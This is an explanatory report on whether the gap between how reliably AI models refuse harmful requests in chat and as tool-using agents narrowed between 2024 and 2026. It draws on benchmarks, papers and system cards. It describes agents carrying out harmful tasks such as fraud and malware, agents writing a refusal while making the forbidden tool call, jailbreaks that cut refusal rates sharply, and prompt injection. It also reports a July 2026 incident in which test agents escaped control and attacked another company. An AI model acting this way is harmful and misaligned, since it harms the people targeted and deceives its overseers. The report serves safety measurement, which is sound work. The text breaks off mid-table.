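# Has the safety gap between chat and agent use narrowed in newer AI models?

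## What is the chat-to-agent safety gap, and how can it be compared across releases?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or breaking into a computer. Testers usually check this training by typing a harmful request in a chat and reading the reply. The same models now also work as agents, which means they act through tools such as a browser, a command line or a database, usually over several steps. A model that declines a harmful request in chat may carry it out once it has tools. The chat-to-agent safety gap is how much less reliably a model declines harmful requests as an agent than in chat.

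Developers have begun to train their models on agent tasks as well as conversations, so the gap may have narrowed across the frontier models (the most capable of their day) released between 2024 and 2026. The gap is the difference between two rates, one for chat and one for agent use, so comparing an older model with a newer one requires four rates. Any of them can change for reasons other than the agent becoming safer.

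### What a harness adds

In a chat the model's reply goes to a person, who decides what to do with it. The model cannot open a file or send a payment by itself. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, argue that a model becomes an agent only when surrounding software supplies, at a minimum, memory that lasts from one call to the next and tools to act with.

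That software, called the harness, supplies the model's tools, its working loop and its system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message). The loop starts when the harness sends the model the task and a description of each tool. The model replies with prose, a tool call (the name of a tool and the settings to run it with), or both. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again, until the model stops or reaches a limit.

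Gertler and colleagues divide a harness into eight parts: planning, memory, tools, standing instructions, the sandbox (the boundary around the files and networks an agent can reach), permissions (which actions need a person's approval), checks and logs, and mechanisms for retries and time limits. Some of these parts expand what a model can do, and others restrict it. The sandbox and permissions seem similar but can fail separately, because an agent can destroy a user's files without leaving its sandbox.

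Research harnesses are often much simpler than this. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026), an agent is an off-the-shelf model with a handful of tools and no planning module or memory, and the study scores the tool call the model writes without running it. Commercial agents do much more. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes agents that work over many turns, change the state of whatever they work on and adapt to intermediate results. According to the guide, these same abilities make agents harder to evaluate.

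### Why a refusal in words need not stop an action

A model's text and tool calls are separate outputs. The harness runs the tool calls even if the text refuses the request, unless it has been built to check for refusals. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes a model that declined a request on data protection grounds but, in the same run, called the tool that queries patient records. A user who read only the reply would have thought the model had refused.

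One proposed explanation is that safety training has mostly rewarded and penalised text, while the model may choose tools through partly separate internal pathways. This is a hypothesis, because behavioural tests alone cannot show what happens inside the model.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this. The study gave eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the same harmful requests in four stages. The models received the requests first in plain chat, then with a system prompt that described an agent's role but supplied no tools, then with visible tools and an instruction to answer in prose, and finally with an instruction to act. The agent role alone hardly changed how often the models refused. Making tools visible lowered refusal in all eight models and accounted for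 35% to 88% of the total drop, or 23% to 62% when the researchers removed a conflicting instruction to emit tool calls. So a good part of the change occurs before the models are told to act.

The researchers could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones in both settings by examining the models' internal activity. With tools, though, a request had to register as considerably more harmful before the model refused it. Gupta and colleagues used a different method and found something similar. In four of five models, an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in the tool setting. When they restored the signal to its chat level, most of the unsafe calls persisted in four of the five models, and where a call did disappear, the model had usually stopped calling tools at all. The weaker signal is therefore only part of the explanation. Both groups studied open-weight models of 70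 billion parameters or fewer, and it is not known whether the largest commercial models work the same way internally.

Longer contexts may also weaken refusals. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) attributes part of the weaker refusal in MLLMs (models that handle images as well as text) to accumulated tool results, which make the original harmful request less prominent.

### Three failures, and the one that chat can match

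Agents cause harm in at least three ways, which call for different tests.

A user may ask an agent to do something harmful, such as make a fraudulent transfer, and the agent may do it.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the agent from its user's task. The user is innocent, and if the attack succeeds, the agent obeys the attacker.

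An unrequested harmful action is a harmful or unauthorised step that an agent takes without being asked. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, although the testers had not asked them to (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Only a user's harmful task has a direct counterpart in chat. A tester can give the same request to the same model without tools and see whether it refuses. In a prompt injection, the user's own request is legitimate, so the agent should complete it and ignore the planted instruction. Gupta and colleagues note that their matched requests cannot produce such cases. When an agent takes a harmful action that nobody requested, there is no harmful request to refuse, and so no chat rate to compare with. Both failures matter for agent safety, and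 one can track their rates across releases. But if a developer halves its rate of successful prompt injections, that does not show whether the chat-to-agent gap has changed.

### Three measures

Chat harmlessness is the share of harmful requests in conversation that a model declines or redirects safely. Agentic harmlessness is the share of harmful tasks that a model with tools does not carry out. The simplest measure subtracts one from the other:

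Chat-to-agent gap = chat harmlessness − agentic harmlessness, in percentage points

This figure is the easiest to compute, since it takes only two published percentages, but it is also the most prone to error, because those percentages may come from different sets of requests.

A paired test puts the same harmful request to a model once as chat and once with tools. It allows a finer measure, which Gupta and colleagues call conditioned divergence:

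Conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat and then acted on unsafely with tools ÷ requests refused in chat

This isolates the cases where the model evidently could refuse and, with tools, did not hold back.

The remaining measure needs no chat run at all. It takes runs with tools only, and counts those in which the model refuses in text while making the forbidden call:

Refusal-with-action rate = runs with both a written refusal and a forbidden call ÷ all runs

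Cartagena and Teixeira call this figure GAP, which can be confused with the chat-to-agent gap. It measures how far one can trust a model's refusal in its text. A model that never refuses also scores zero, so a rate of zero does not prove that a model is safe.

The measured rate at which models refuse in writing but also make a harmful tool call depends heavily on the denominator, so rates with different denominators can't be compared directly. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, Cartagena and Teixeira report a written refusal together with a forbidden call in 28% of all runs. Those same runs make up 79% of the runs that contained a written refusal. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, divide instead by the tool calls that models made in response to harmful requests, and find a written refusal alongside 33.6% of them.

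### An invented example

Suppose a tester puts 100 paired requests to an older and a newer model.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in chat | 90 | 80 |
| Refused in chat, acted on unsafely with tools | 45 | 20 |
| Not refused in chat, acted on unsafely with tools | 10 | 20 |
| Chat harmlessness | 90% | 80% |
| Agentic harmlessness | 45% | 60% |
| Chat-to-agent gap | 45 points | 20 points |
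| Conditioned divergence | 50% | 25% |

The older model acts unsafely on 55 requests in all, which leaves an agentic harmlessness of 45% and a gap of 45 points. The newer one acts unsafely on 40, and its gap is 20 points. The gap has narrowed by 25 points, which looks like a large improvement. But the narrowing has two sources:

Narrowing = rise in agentic harmlessness + fall in chat harmlessness = 15 + 10 = 25 points

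Only 15 of the 25 points come from the agent becoming safer, and the other 10 come from the model becoming less safe in chat. A gap could close entirely this way, with no change in the agent, so a reader needs both rates as well as the difference between them.

Conditioned divergence gives some protection against this, but less than it seems. Gupta and colleagues present it as unaffected by how often a model refuses in chat. That is true if the refusals a model gives up are representative of all its refusals, but they may not be. If the older model stopped refusing 10 of the 45 requests that it refuses in chat but acts on unsafely with tools, and its behaviour with tools stayed the same, its gap would fall from 45 points to 35, and its conditioned divergence from 50% to about 44% (35 out of 80).

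The gap equals the share of requests that a model refuses in chat but acts on with tools, minus the share that it goes along with in chat but does not act on with tools. The second share is zero in the invented example, but in real models it can be large enough to make the gap negative. In the test by Gupta and colleagues, Command R 7B, a small model from the company Cohere, refused 67% of harmful requests in chat and made an unsafe call on 11% of them with tools, a gap of about minus 22 points. This does not show that tools made the model safer, because conditioned divergence was still 10%, and the model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, unsafely every time.

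Chance also makes the result less precise. If the two models' results are treated as independent samples, the 25-point narrowing in the example has a 95% margin of error of about 12.5 points either way. A test of 100 requests could therefore show that the gap had narrowed, but it could not reliably distinguish a narrowing of 15 points from one of 35.

### What a fair comparison of two releases needs

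*Boiling the Frog* (2026), an agent safety benchmark, treats the system under test as a combination of a model, a harness and an environment. To learn what a new release has changed, testers should swap the model and keep everything else the same, including the tasks, harness, system prompt, outside safeguards and grader. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) concludes that a safety test of the bare model does not replace a test of the agent, and that testers should repeat the agent test whenever the model, instructions, tools or control logic change.

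The chat-to-agent safety gap can be compared across releases only if the test set stays the same, because measured safety depends heavily on the tasks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three kinds of harness. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results, while the type of harness explained 0.5%. Turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. Differences in wording between paired chat and agent prompts also matter. In the test by Gupta and colleagues, the chat prompts didn't mention tools and the tool prompts named particular ones, so the effect of wording could not be separated from the effect of tools.

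Although the harness had a small average effect in that study, it can still distort a comparison between two particular models. One of the three harnesses split each question among several model calls and merged the answers. On questions that test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, this harness lowered the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. The study's benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal (refusing acceptable requests), not harmful tasks with tools. *HarnessRisk* (2026) does test agents performing tasks, across 14 combinations of model and harness, and it also reports that the safety ranking of models can change substantially between harnesses.

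Developers train models with particular harnesses, as Gertler and colleagues point out. If a comparison keeps the harness constant, a new model may behave worse in the old harness than it does in the product people use. Running both models in both harnesses would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the harness.

The system prompt can greatly change how safely a model behaves. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models under three system prompts: one neutral, one that stressed safety, and one that encouraged tool use. Across prompts, the share of runs without a forbidden call varied by 21 points in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the steadiest model, and by 57 points in GPT-5.2, from 16% to 73%. Differences that large could hide a change between two releases. OpenAI reports an even larger effect in a test it built after the July incident. Its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure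 can drop more than 100-fold under ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. Gertler and colleagues caution that this is a developer's figure for one evaluation and should not be applied generally. The comparison also changes the harness and the prompt together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

Outside safeguards, such as filters, monitors and blocking rules, sit between a model and the world and can change outcomes without changing the model. When Cartagena and Teixeira switched on rules that blocked forbidden calls, the rate at which private data appeared in replies fell by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model. The models attempted the forbidden calls about as often as before, though the test could have missed an effect smaller than 10 to 13 points. A release tested with such rules on will therefore look safer than one tested with them off if the tester counts what got through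 rather than what the model attempted. Testers can leave safeguards on to measure the product or turn them off to measure the model, but they need to use the same setting for both releases.

Graders differ in what they count. Gringras found that detecting refusals by keyword, instead of using a language model as judge, would have created, reversed or overstated four of five findings. Rodríguez and colleagues graded chat with a judge model and agent runs by checking the tool calls, and they acknowledge that this difference may account for part of the gap they measured. If the mismatch is the same for both releases, it should largely cancel out when their gaps are compared, though it still distorts the size of each gap. A grader that checks only tool calls can miss the harm altogether. In the test by Nawal and colleagues, Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, called the web-retrieval tool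 on just 7.8% of harmful requests, but it often wrote a harmful answer without the tool, and 67.2% of its responses were harmful.

Even when all five conditions are met, a model can score well because it rarely calls its tools. Under the neutral prompt in *Mind the GAP*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no tool calls in 74% of its runs, and 80% of its runs had no forbidden calls, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Among runs with at least one tool call, only 11% to 24% had no forbidden calls across all six models. Harmless tasks in the same harness help show whether a newer model has learned to refuse harmful work or just calls tools less often.

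## How large was the gap in the models of 2024?

The gap was wide for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. Two tests published that October measured it at about 23 points and 62 points for the same version of the model. The first mainly measures how models handle harmful tasks with simulated tools, and adds a small comparison with chat. The second compares chat directly with an agent that uses a web browser. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the gap was probably no more than about 11 points.

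### Harmful tasks with simulated tools

Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 110 harmful tasks for *AgentHarm*, ten in each of eleven categories: fraud, cybercrime, self-harm, harassment, sexual content, copyright, drugs, disinformation, hate, violence and terrorism. The team, mostly from Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, made every task openly malicious so that no model could mistake it for an innocent request.

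Each task needs two to eight tools, usually in a set order because later steps depend on what earlier ones return. In one task, the user wants a website for trading illegal drugs anonymously and somewhere to host it. The model works with simulated tools instead of a real search engine or email account. The whole benchmark has 104 of these tools, which return prepared results and affect nothing outside the test. If the model requests a file that does not exist, the tool returns an error and the model can try again.

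Each task comes in four forms. Two give full details and two leave some out, and one of each pair includes a hint about which tool to call first. That makes 440 tasks, of which 264 form the public test set. Another 132 stay private in case the public tasks end up in training data. The 264 public tasks are four versions of 66 underlying ones, so they carry less information than 264 separate requests would.

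Every harmful task has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. In the drug example, the website sells handmade crafts instead. The models almost never refused the harmless versions, so their scores on those versions show how well each can do this kind of work.

Grading produces two figures, a harm score and a refusal rate. The harm score measures how much of the task the agent completed. Human-written checks test for particular steps, such as a payment made with the right card number, and a run can earn partial credit. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic. For the refusal rate, a language model reads the agent's messages and decides whether the agent refused. An agent that accepts a task but does it badly gets a low harm score and is not counted as refusing.

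These are the results on the public test set when the researchers simply asked, with no attempt to get round the models' safety training:

| Model | Refused | Harm score | Score on harmful tasks not refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8% | 62.2% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0% | 62.5% | 77.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.2% | 14.4% | 72.2% | 66.8% |
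| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 91.0% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 75.5% | 7.4% | 29.3% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 15.7% | 69.5% | 64.6% |
| Mistral Small 2 | 7.2% | 72.0% | 75.8% | 71.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 83.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 70.5% | 14.0% | 45.7% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 91.2% | 4.3% | 33.2% | 38.6% |

The two Mistral AI models complied with nearly all the tasks, as did OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o mini refused about a fifth of the tasks, and GPT-4o refused about half. The Claude, Gemini and Llama models refused most of them.

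These figures alone don't show a gap between chat and agent use. Mistral Large 2 refused almost nothing as an agent, but it may also refuse very little in chat, and the researchers published no chat results for it.

The system prompt strongly affected how often the models refused, as it did in the later test by Cartagena and Teixeira. The default prompt told the models to call all necessary tools and not to ask the user follow-up questions. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added an instruction to refuse malicious or illegal activity, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 48.9% to 82.6%, and Mistral Large 2's from 1.1% to 32.7%. So GPT-4o could apparently identify most of these tasks as harmful, but it went ahead with many of them under the default prompt.

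A high refusal rate also gave little assurance against a determined user. The researchers adapted a chat jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, for use on agents. It cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals from 85.2% to 16.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 78.4% to 3.5%, while Llama-3.1 405B still refused 92.0%. The jailbroken agents generally performed harmful tasks about as well as harmless ones.

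### How much safety came from failure

Agentic harmlessness counts a refusal and a failed attempt the same way. Because the harm score allows partial credit, 100% minus the harm score only approximates agentic harmlessness, but it is close enough to show how much of a model's apparent safety came from refusing.

For the strongest models, nearly all of the harmlessness score came from refusals, and failed attempts added only one to three percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86.5% harmless on this measure and refused 85.2% of the tasks. GPT-4o scored 51.6% and refused 48.9%.

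Failure added far more to the apparent safety of weaker agents. GPT-3.5 Turbo seems 37.8% harmless, but it refused under 1% of the tasks, so almost all of its apparent safety was incompetence. Failure accounts for about 17 points of Gemini 1.0 Pro's harmlessness score and about 15 points of Llama-3.1 70B's.

This also distorts the ranking of models. Llama-3.1 70B and Claude 3 Opus have almost the same harm score, 14.0% and 14.4%, yet Llama accepted twice as many harmful tasks, 29.5% against 14.8%. If Llama had performed as well on the tasks it accepted as GPT-4o did on those it accepted, its harm score would have nearly doubled to about 27%, with no change in refusals. Gemini 1.0 Pro has about half the harm score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet despite refusing less often.

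The Llama models' weakness may be partly due to the harness. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that these models often failed to write tool calls in the required format, even with a special prompt to help them. A harness better suited to the models could have raised their harm scores even if they refused just as often.

A low score on accepted tasks doesn't always mean the agent was weak, though. On the private test set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73.5% of the tasks and scored 37.4% on the rest, compared with 91.0% on the public set. Under the jailbreak, it scored 80.7% on the private tasks it did not refuse, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain the low score. The model may have held back in ways that the refusal judge did not count.

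Refusal rates are therefore the better baseline for most 2024 models. Harm scores lead to similar conclusions for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they make the weaker agents look safer than refusal rates do.

### The same requests in chat and in a browser

Andriushchenko and colleagues also rewrote some tasks as similar chat requests that a model could answer without tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests and 50.0% of the agent tasks, a gap of about 23 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%, a gap of about 7 points. Claude 3 Opus and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku also had gaps of about 7 points.

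The sample was small. The paper mentions 76 tasks, but its percentages fit a set of 44, which would mean that each Claude model refused only three more requests in chat than as an agent. Treating the chat and agent results as independent samples of 44 gives a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points for GPT-4o and about ±11 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The GPT-4o gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, and no individual Claude gap is statistically distinguishable from zero.

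The jailbreak widened Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap to 43 points because it worked much better on the agent than in chat. It reversed the gap for Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 90.9% of the jailbroken requests as an agent and 72.7% in chat.

The main purpose of the browser study, *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024), was to compare agent use with chat. The researchers assembled 100 harmful behaviours, each with a chat version and a browser version. In one pair, the chat user asks for an email persuading someone to share their social security number, and the browser user asks the agent to write the email to a particular address. The researchers kept the meaning the same and added only the details an agent would need.

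*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the study, describes tests of 100 harmful behaviours. In 47 of them, the agent must produce and spread harmful content. The other 53 are harmful interactions with a website, such as repeated attempts to log in to someone else's account, where each click may be innocent on its own. The agents ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness, for at most ten steps. The researchers tested 77 of the behaviours on 40 imitation websites. The other 23 needed the real internet, so they watched those runs in case they had to intervene.

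The graders counted attempts at harm whether or not they succeeded, so weak agents were less likely than in AgentHarm to look safe just because they failed. GPT-4o judged most of the runs, and ten of the behaviours were graded by counting the agent's actions. The researchers also checked that each agent could complete ten harmless tasks, and they dropped a second harness whose agents could not.

GPT-4o went along with 12% of the harmful requests in chat and attempted 74% of them in the browser. Its chat harmlessness was 88% and its agentic harmlessness 26%, a gap of 62 points. With 100 requests in each setting, the margin of error on the gap is about 11 points either way.

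| Model | Attempted when asked directly | Attempted after people rewrote refused requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | 65% |
| o1-mini | 24% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 13% | 63% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 10% | 73% |

The first column of figures also shows the largest gap each model could have had. A model that refused everything in chat would have a gap equal to the share of behaviours its agent attempted, and any compliance in chat would make the gap smaller. The gap was therefore at most 10 points for Llama-3.1 405B, 11 for Claude 3 Opus and 22 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kumar and colleagues report the smallest drops in refusal for Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1 405B, and the largest for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering,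 attempted far fewer behaviours than GPT-4o, so the gap varied widely even among one company's models.

The researchers also tested two possible causes separately. They put a web page of about 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) before the chat requests, to imitate the long inputs that agents receive. Only Gemini became noticeably more compliant. They then gave the models simple tools, such as one for sending email, without the browser harness, and the models remained about as safe as in chat. The researchers suggest that developers had included tool calls in their safety training but not full agent work.

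That differs from the later result of Rodríguez and colleagues, who found that the models they tested refused less once tools were visible. The two studies used different models and prompts, and neither shows which pattern is more typical.

### The figure of 98 out of 100

In an often-repeated result from the browser study, a GPT-4o agent pursued 98 of the 100 behaviours after people rewrote the requests. Cartagena and Teixeira repeat this result and add that the model did this "despite refusing the same requests in chat".

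The original study confirms the figure of 98 but not the comparison with chat. The researchers rewrote only the requests that an agent had refused when asked directly. GPT-4o first attempted 74 behaviours and refused 26, then attempted 24 of those 26 after the requests were rewritten, for a total of 98.

In chat, GPT-4o received only the plain requests, and it went along with 12 of them. The study reports no chat results for the rewritten requests, which might have worked in chat too. Subtracting 12 from 98 would combine the effect of the browser with the effect of the rewriting. The 98 shows how easily people could persuade this agent to comply, but the gap between chat and agent use on the plain requests remains 62 points.

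Rewriting the requests had a larger effect on the models that had seemed safe, so a small gap on plain requests did not mean that an agent was hard to misuse. Llama-3.1 405B attempted only 10% of the behaviours when asked directly, the fewest of any model, but it attempted 73% after rewriting, more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Why the two tests disagree about GPT-4o

Both tests included five of the same models and ranked their safety as agents fairly similarly. Llama-3.1 405B failed to refuse 9% of AgentHarm tasks and attempted 10% of the browser behaviours. The corresponding figures were 15% and 11% for Claude 3 Opus, 15% and 22% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22% and 25% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 51% and 74% for GPT-4o.

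Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between GPT-4o's gaps of 23 and 62 points. About 15 of the 39 points of difference come from the chat results, where GPT-4o refused 72.7% of requests in AgentHarm and was harmless on 88% in the browser study. One likely reason is that AgentHarm's chat figure counts only refusals, whereas the browser study also counts replies that contain nothing harmful.

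The other 24 points come from the difference between the two agent tests. GPT-4o failed to refuse 50% of the tasks in AgentHarm and acted on 74% of the behaviours in the browser test. The harness may explain part of this difference. In some of the browser runs that Kumar and colleagues publish, an agent refuses, sometimes several times in a row, and then acts when the harness runs the loop again. An agent in such a loop may need to refuse ten times, while a chat model needs to refuse only once. Kumar and colleagues don't count how often this happens, so its share of the gap is unknown. The tasks also differ, since AgentHarm's are openly malicious and many of the browser behaviours consist of steps that look ordinary one at a time.

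*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that a web agent built by Chiang and colleagues failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, while the same model refused all of them when used on its own.

Any later claim of progress therefore depends heavily on the baseline. A 20-point gap in a successor to GPT-4o would be about two thirds smaller than the browser study's figure, but almost the same as AgentHarm's.

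## What do Anthropic's system cards show from release to release?

A system card is a developer's report of its tests of a model at release. Anthropic's cards are the longest published series on how models respond to harmful tasks as agents. Anthropic reports that its newest small model refuses far more of these tasks than the previous version did. Refusal rates for its larger 2026 models have not risen steadily. The biggest gain between two of them came in July, when Claude Opus 5 refused about 94% of harmful computer tasks, compared with about 82% for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, refused about 80%.

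Anthropic tests chat and agent use with different requests, so subtracting one rate from the other gives only a rough estimate of the gap. That estimate can rise even when the actual gap is shrinking, and vice versa.

### The three tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the current tests.

The chat test sends a model one harmful request at a time, with no earlier conversation. The requests cover 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The score is the share of replies that don't help with the requested harm, so a safe redirection counts as well as a refusal. Anthropic reports this score for the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, and for claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site. Only the claude.ai setting has a system prompt, which includes safety instructions. A matching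 set of acceptable requests on sensitive subjects measures over-refusal.

The coding test uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with its standard tools and system prompt. It has 61 malicious prompts, which ask for things like malware or software that monitors someone without their consent. Another 61 prompts are sensitive but permitted, such as requests to check a website for vulnerabilities. Each prompt runs ten times, for a total of 1,220 runs. Anthropic reports how often the model refuses the malicious prompts and how often it succeeds on the permitted ones.

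In the computer-use test, the model operates a sandboxed computer through its screen and command line. The 112 harmful tasks cover surveillance and unauthorised data collection, harmful content, and abuse at scale. The score is the share of tasks the model refuses.

Anthropic runs all three tests without the extra safeguards in its products, such as real-time monitoring.

### From Opus 4 to the models of early 2026

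In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) already reported safety tests for computer use and coding in its card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published that September, also covers the model's safety when it works autonomously.

The tests changed between releases. In the Opus 4.6 card of February 2026, Anthropic included a set of harder chat requests, both harmful and acceptable. By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, the coding test had new requests for ransomware, according to *Claude Code*, a third party's transcription of that model's card. Comparing the 2025 scores with the latest ones therefore means comparing results from different tests.

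The clearest early evidence of a gap came from pilot tests, separate from the regular ones, in which Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface. According to the Opus 4.6 card, as quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic found kinds of misuse that were "absent or much rarer in text-only interactions". It concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in graphical settings. Opus 4.5 produced similar results.

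Some of the failures were serious. In a separate report that month, Anthropic described cases where the models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons, as Axios reported in *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

Small models provide the best measure of longer-term change, because Anthropic published scores for an old and a new one side by side. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its system cards:

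| | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding requests refused | 66.6% | 84.3% |
| Permitted coding requests completed | 88.7% | 98.9% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | 58.9% | 82.6% |

Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, had a refusal rate 17.7 percentage points higher than Haiku 4.5's on the malicious coding requests and 23.7 points higher on the computer tasks. The gap between chat and agent use almost certainly narrowed too. The computer-use gap could have stayed the same only if chat harmlessness had also risen by 23.7 points. Haiku 4.5 would then have been harmless on at most 76% of chat requests, far below the rate of any model in Anthropic's recent chat tables.

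This is good evidence of progress between two generations of small models. It doesn't show when the progress happened or whether the larger models improved as much.

### Four releases in the Opus 5 card

In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic scores four releases from May to July 2026 in the same tables, so they can be compared. The chat figures below are from the API without a system prompt, and the last two rows show the chat score minus each agent score.

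| | Opus 4.8 (May) | Mythos 5 (June) | Sonnet 5 (June) | Opus 5 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless in chat | 97.46% | 97.09% | 96.65% | 96.34% |
| Refused in Claude Code | 89.42% | 90.25% | 92.37% | 89.00% |
| Refused in computer use | 81.70% | 85.71% | 84.68% | 93.75% |
| Chat minus coding | 8.04 points | 6.84 points | 4.28 points | 7.34 points |
| Chat minus computer use | 15.76 points | 11.38 points | 11.97 points | 2.59 points |

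All four models did better in chat than in either agent test, by at most 16 points. That is far less than GPT-4o's gap in the browser study by Kumar and colleagues, but the Claude models in that study already had much smaller gaps than GPT-4o. The tests are too different to show whether a gap of 8 or 16 points in 2026 is better or worse than the gaps of the 2024 Claude models.

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the computer-use difference shrank by about 13 points. The sum from the invented example in the first section shows where the change came from:

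Narrowing in computer use = 12.05 points more refusals + 1.12 points less chat harmlessness = 13.17 points

Nearly all of the change came from agent use. Opus 5 refused about 105 of the 112 tasks and Opus 4.8 about 92, a larger difference than chance would likely produce. Anthropic found the gains mainly in tasks that involved gathering information on private individuals or making fraudulent documents.

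Coding looks quite different:

Narrowing in coding = 0.42 points fewer refusals (counted as −0.42) + 1.12 points less chat harmlessness = 0.70 points

The difference between the chat and coding-agent scores shrank entirely because the chat score fell. As a coding agent, Opus 5 refused two or three fewer malicious requests out of 610 runs than Opus 4.8, so its refusal rate was effectively unchanged.

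The choice of chat score can reverse the result for coding. On claude.ai, with its system prompt, Opus 4.8 responded harmlessly to 98.79% of requests and Opus 5 to 98.54%. With these scores, the coding difference grows slightly, from 9.37 to 9.54 points, while the computer-use difference still shrinks greatly, from 17.09 to 4.79 points. The improvement in computer use therefore holds with either chat score, but there is no sign of improvement in coding.

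The Sonnet models, by contrast, improved in Claude Code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 reports that the model refused malicious requests there much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. On the computer tasks, the two models' refusal rates were nearly the same, at 84.68% for Sonnet 5 and 84.82% for Sonnet 4.6. Safer behaviour in one kind of agent work evidently does not guarantee safer behaviour in another, even within one company's models.

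Mythos 5 may have been worse at refusing misuse than the older Mythos Preview. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported that the model scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. In the Opus 5 card, Mythos 5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 on both misuse tests. If the models ranked in the same order in both cards, Mythos Preview refused more than Mythos 5 did.

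### Why the differences are not paired gaps

Anthropic's chat and agent tests differ in their requests, subjects and languages, as well as in whether the model has tools.

The difference in subjects matters most when comparing the chat and coding scores. The coding prompts are all about cyber misuse, while the chat score is an average over 16 policy areas, and models do much better in some of these than in others. Without a system prompt, Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 100% of harmful single requests about child safety and elections, 99.28% of risky requests about suicide and self-harm, and 96.89% of risky requests about disordered eating. It would be fairer to compare Claude Code's score with the score on chat requests about cyber misuse alone.

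A fall in the chat score may have nothing to do with agents. Anthropic traces Opus 5's lower score mainly to replies about illegal drugs and disordered eating, which sometimes gave more practical detail than harm reduction justified. The coding test has no counterpart to these replies, yet they made the gap between chat and coding look smaller.

Anthropic also averages the chat score over seven languages but doesn't describe a similar range for the agent tests. If a model refuses less reliably in some of those languages than in English, its chat average will be lower than its English score, and the gap between chat and an English-language agent test will look too small.

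The instructions and scoring differ too. Claude Code has its own system prompt, while the main chat score comes from a model without one. The chat test gives credit for any reply that doesn't help with the harm, but the agent tests give credit only for refusals, not for failed attempts at the harmful task.

Finally, agents usually work over several steps, while the chat test stops after one reply. Models can become less safe over a longer exchange even if they have no tools. Anthropic tests this with conversations in which another Claude model plays a user who gradually pushes towards something harmful. A model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. Opus 5's scores without a system prompt were:

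| Subject | Single harmful or risky requests | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 100% | 86% |
| Elections | 100% | 91% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.28% | 69% |

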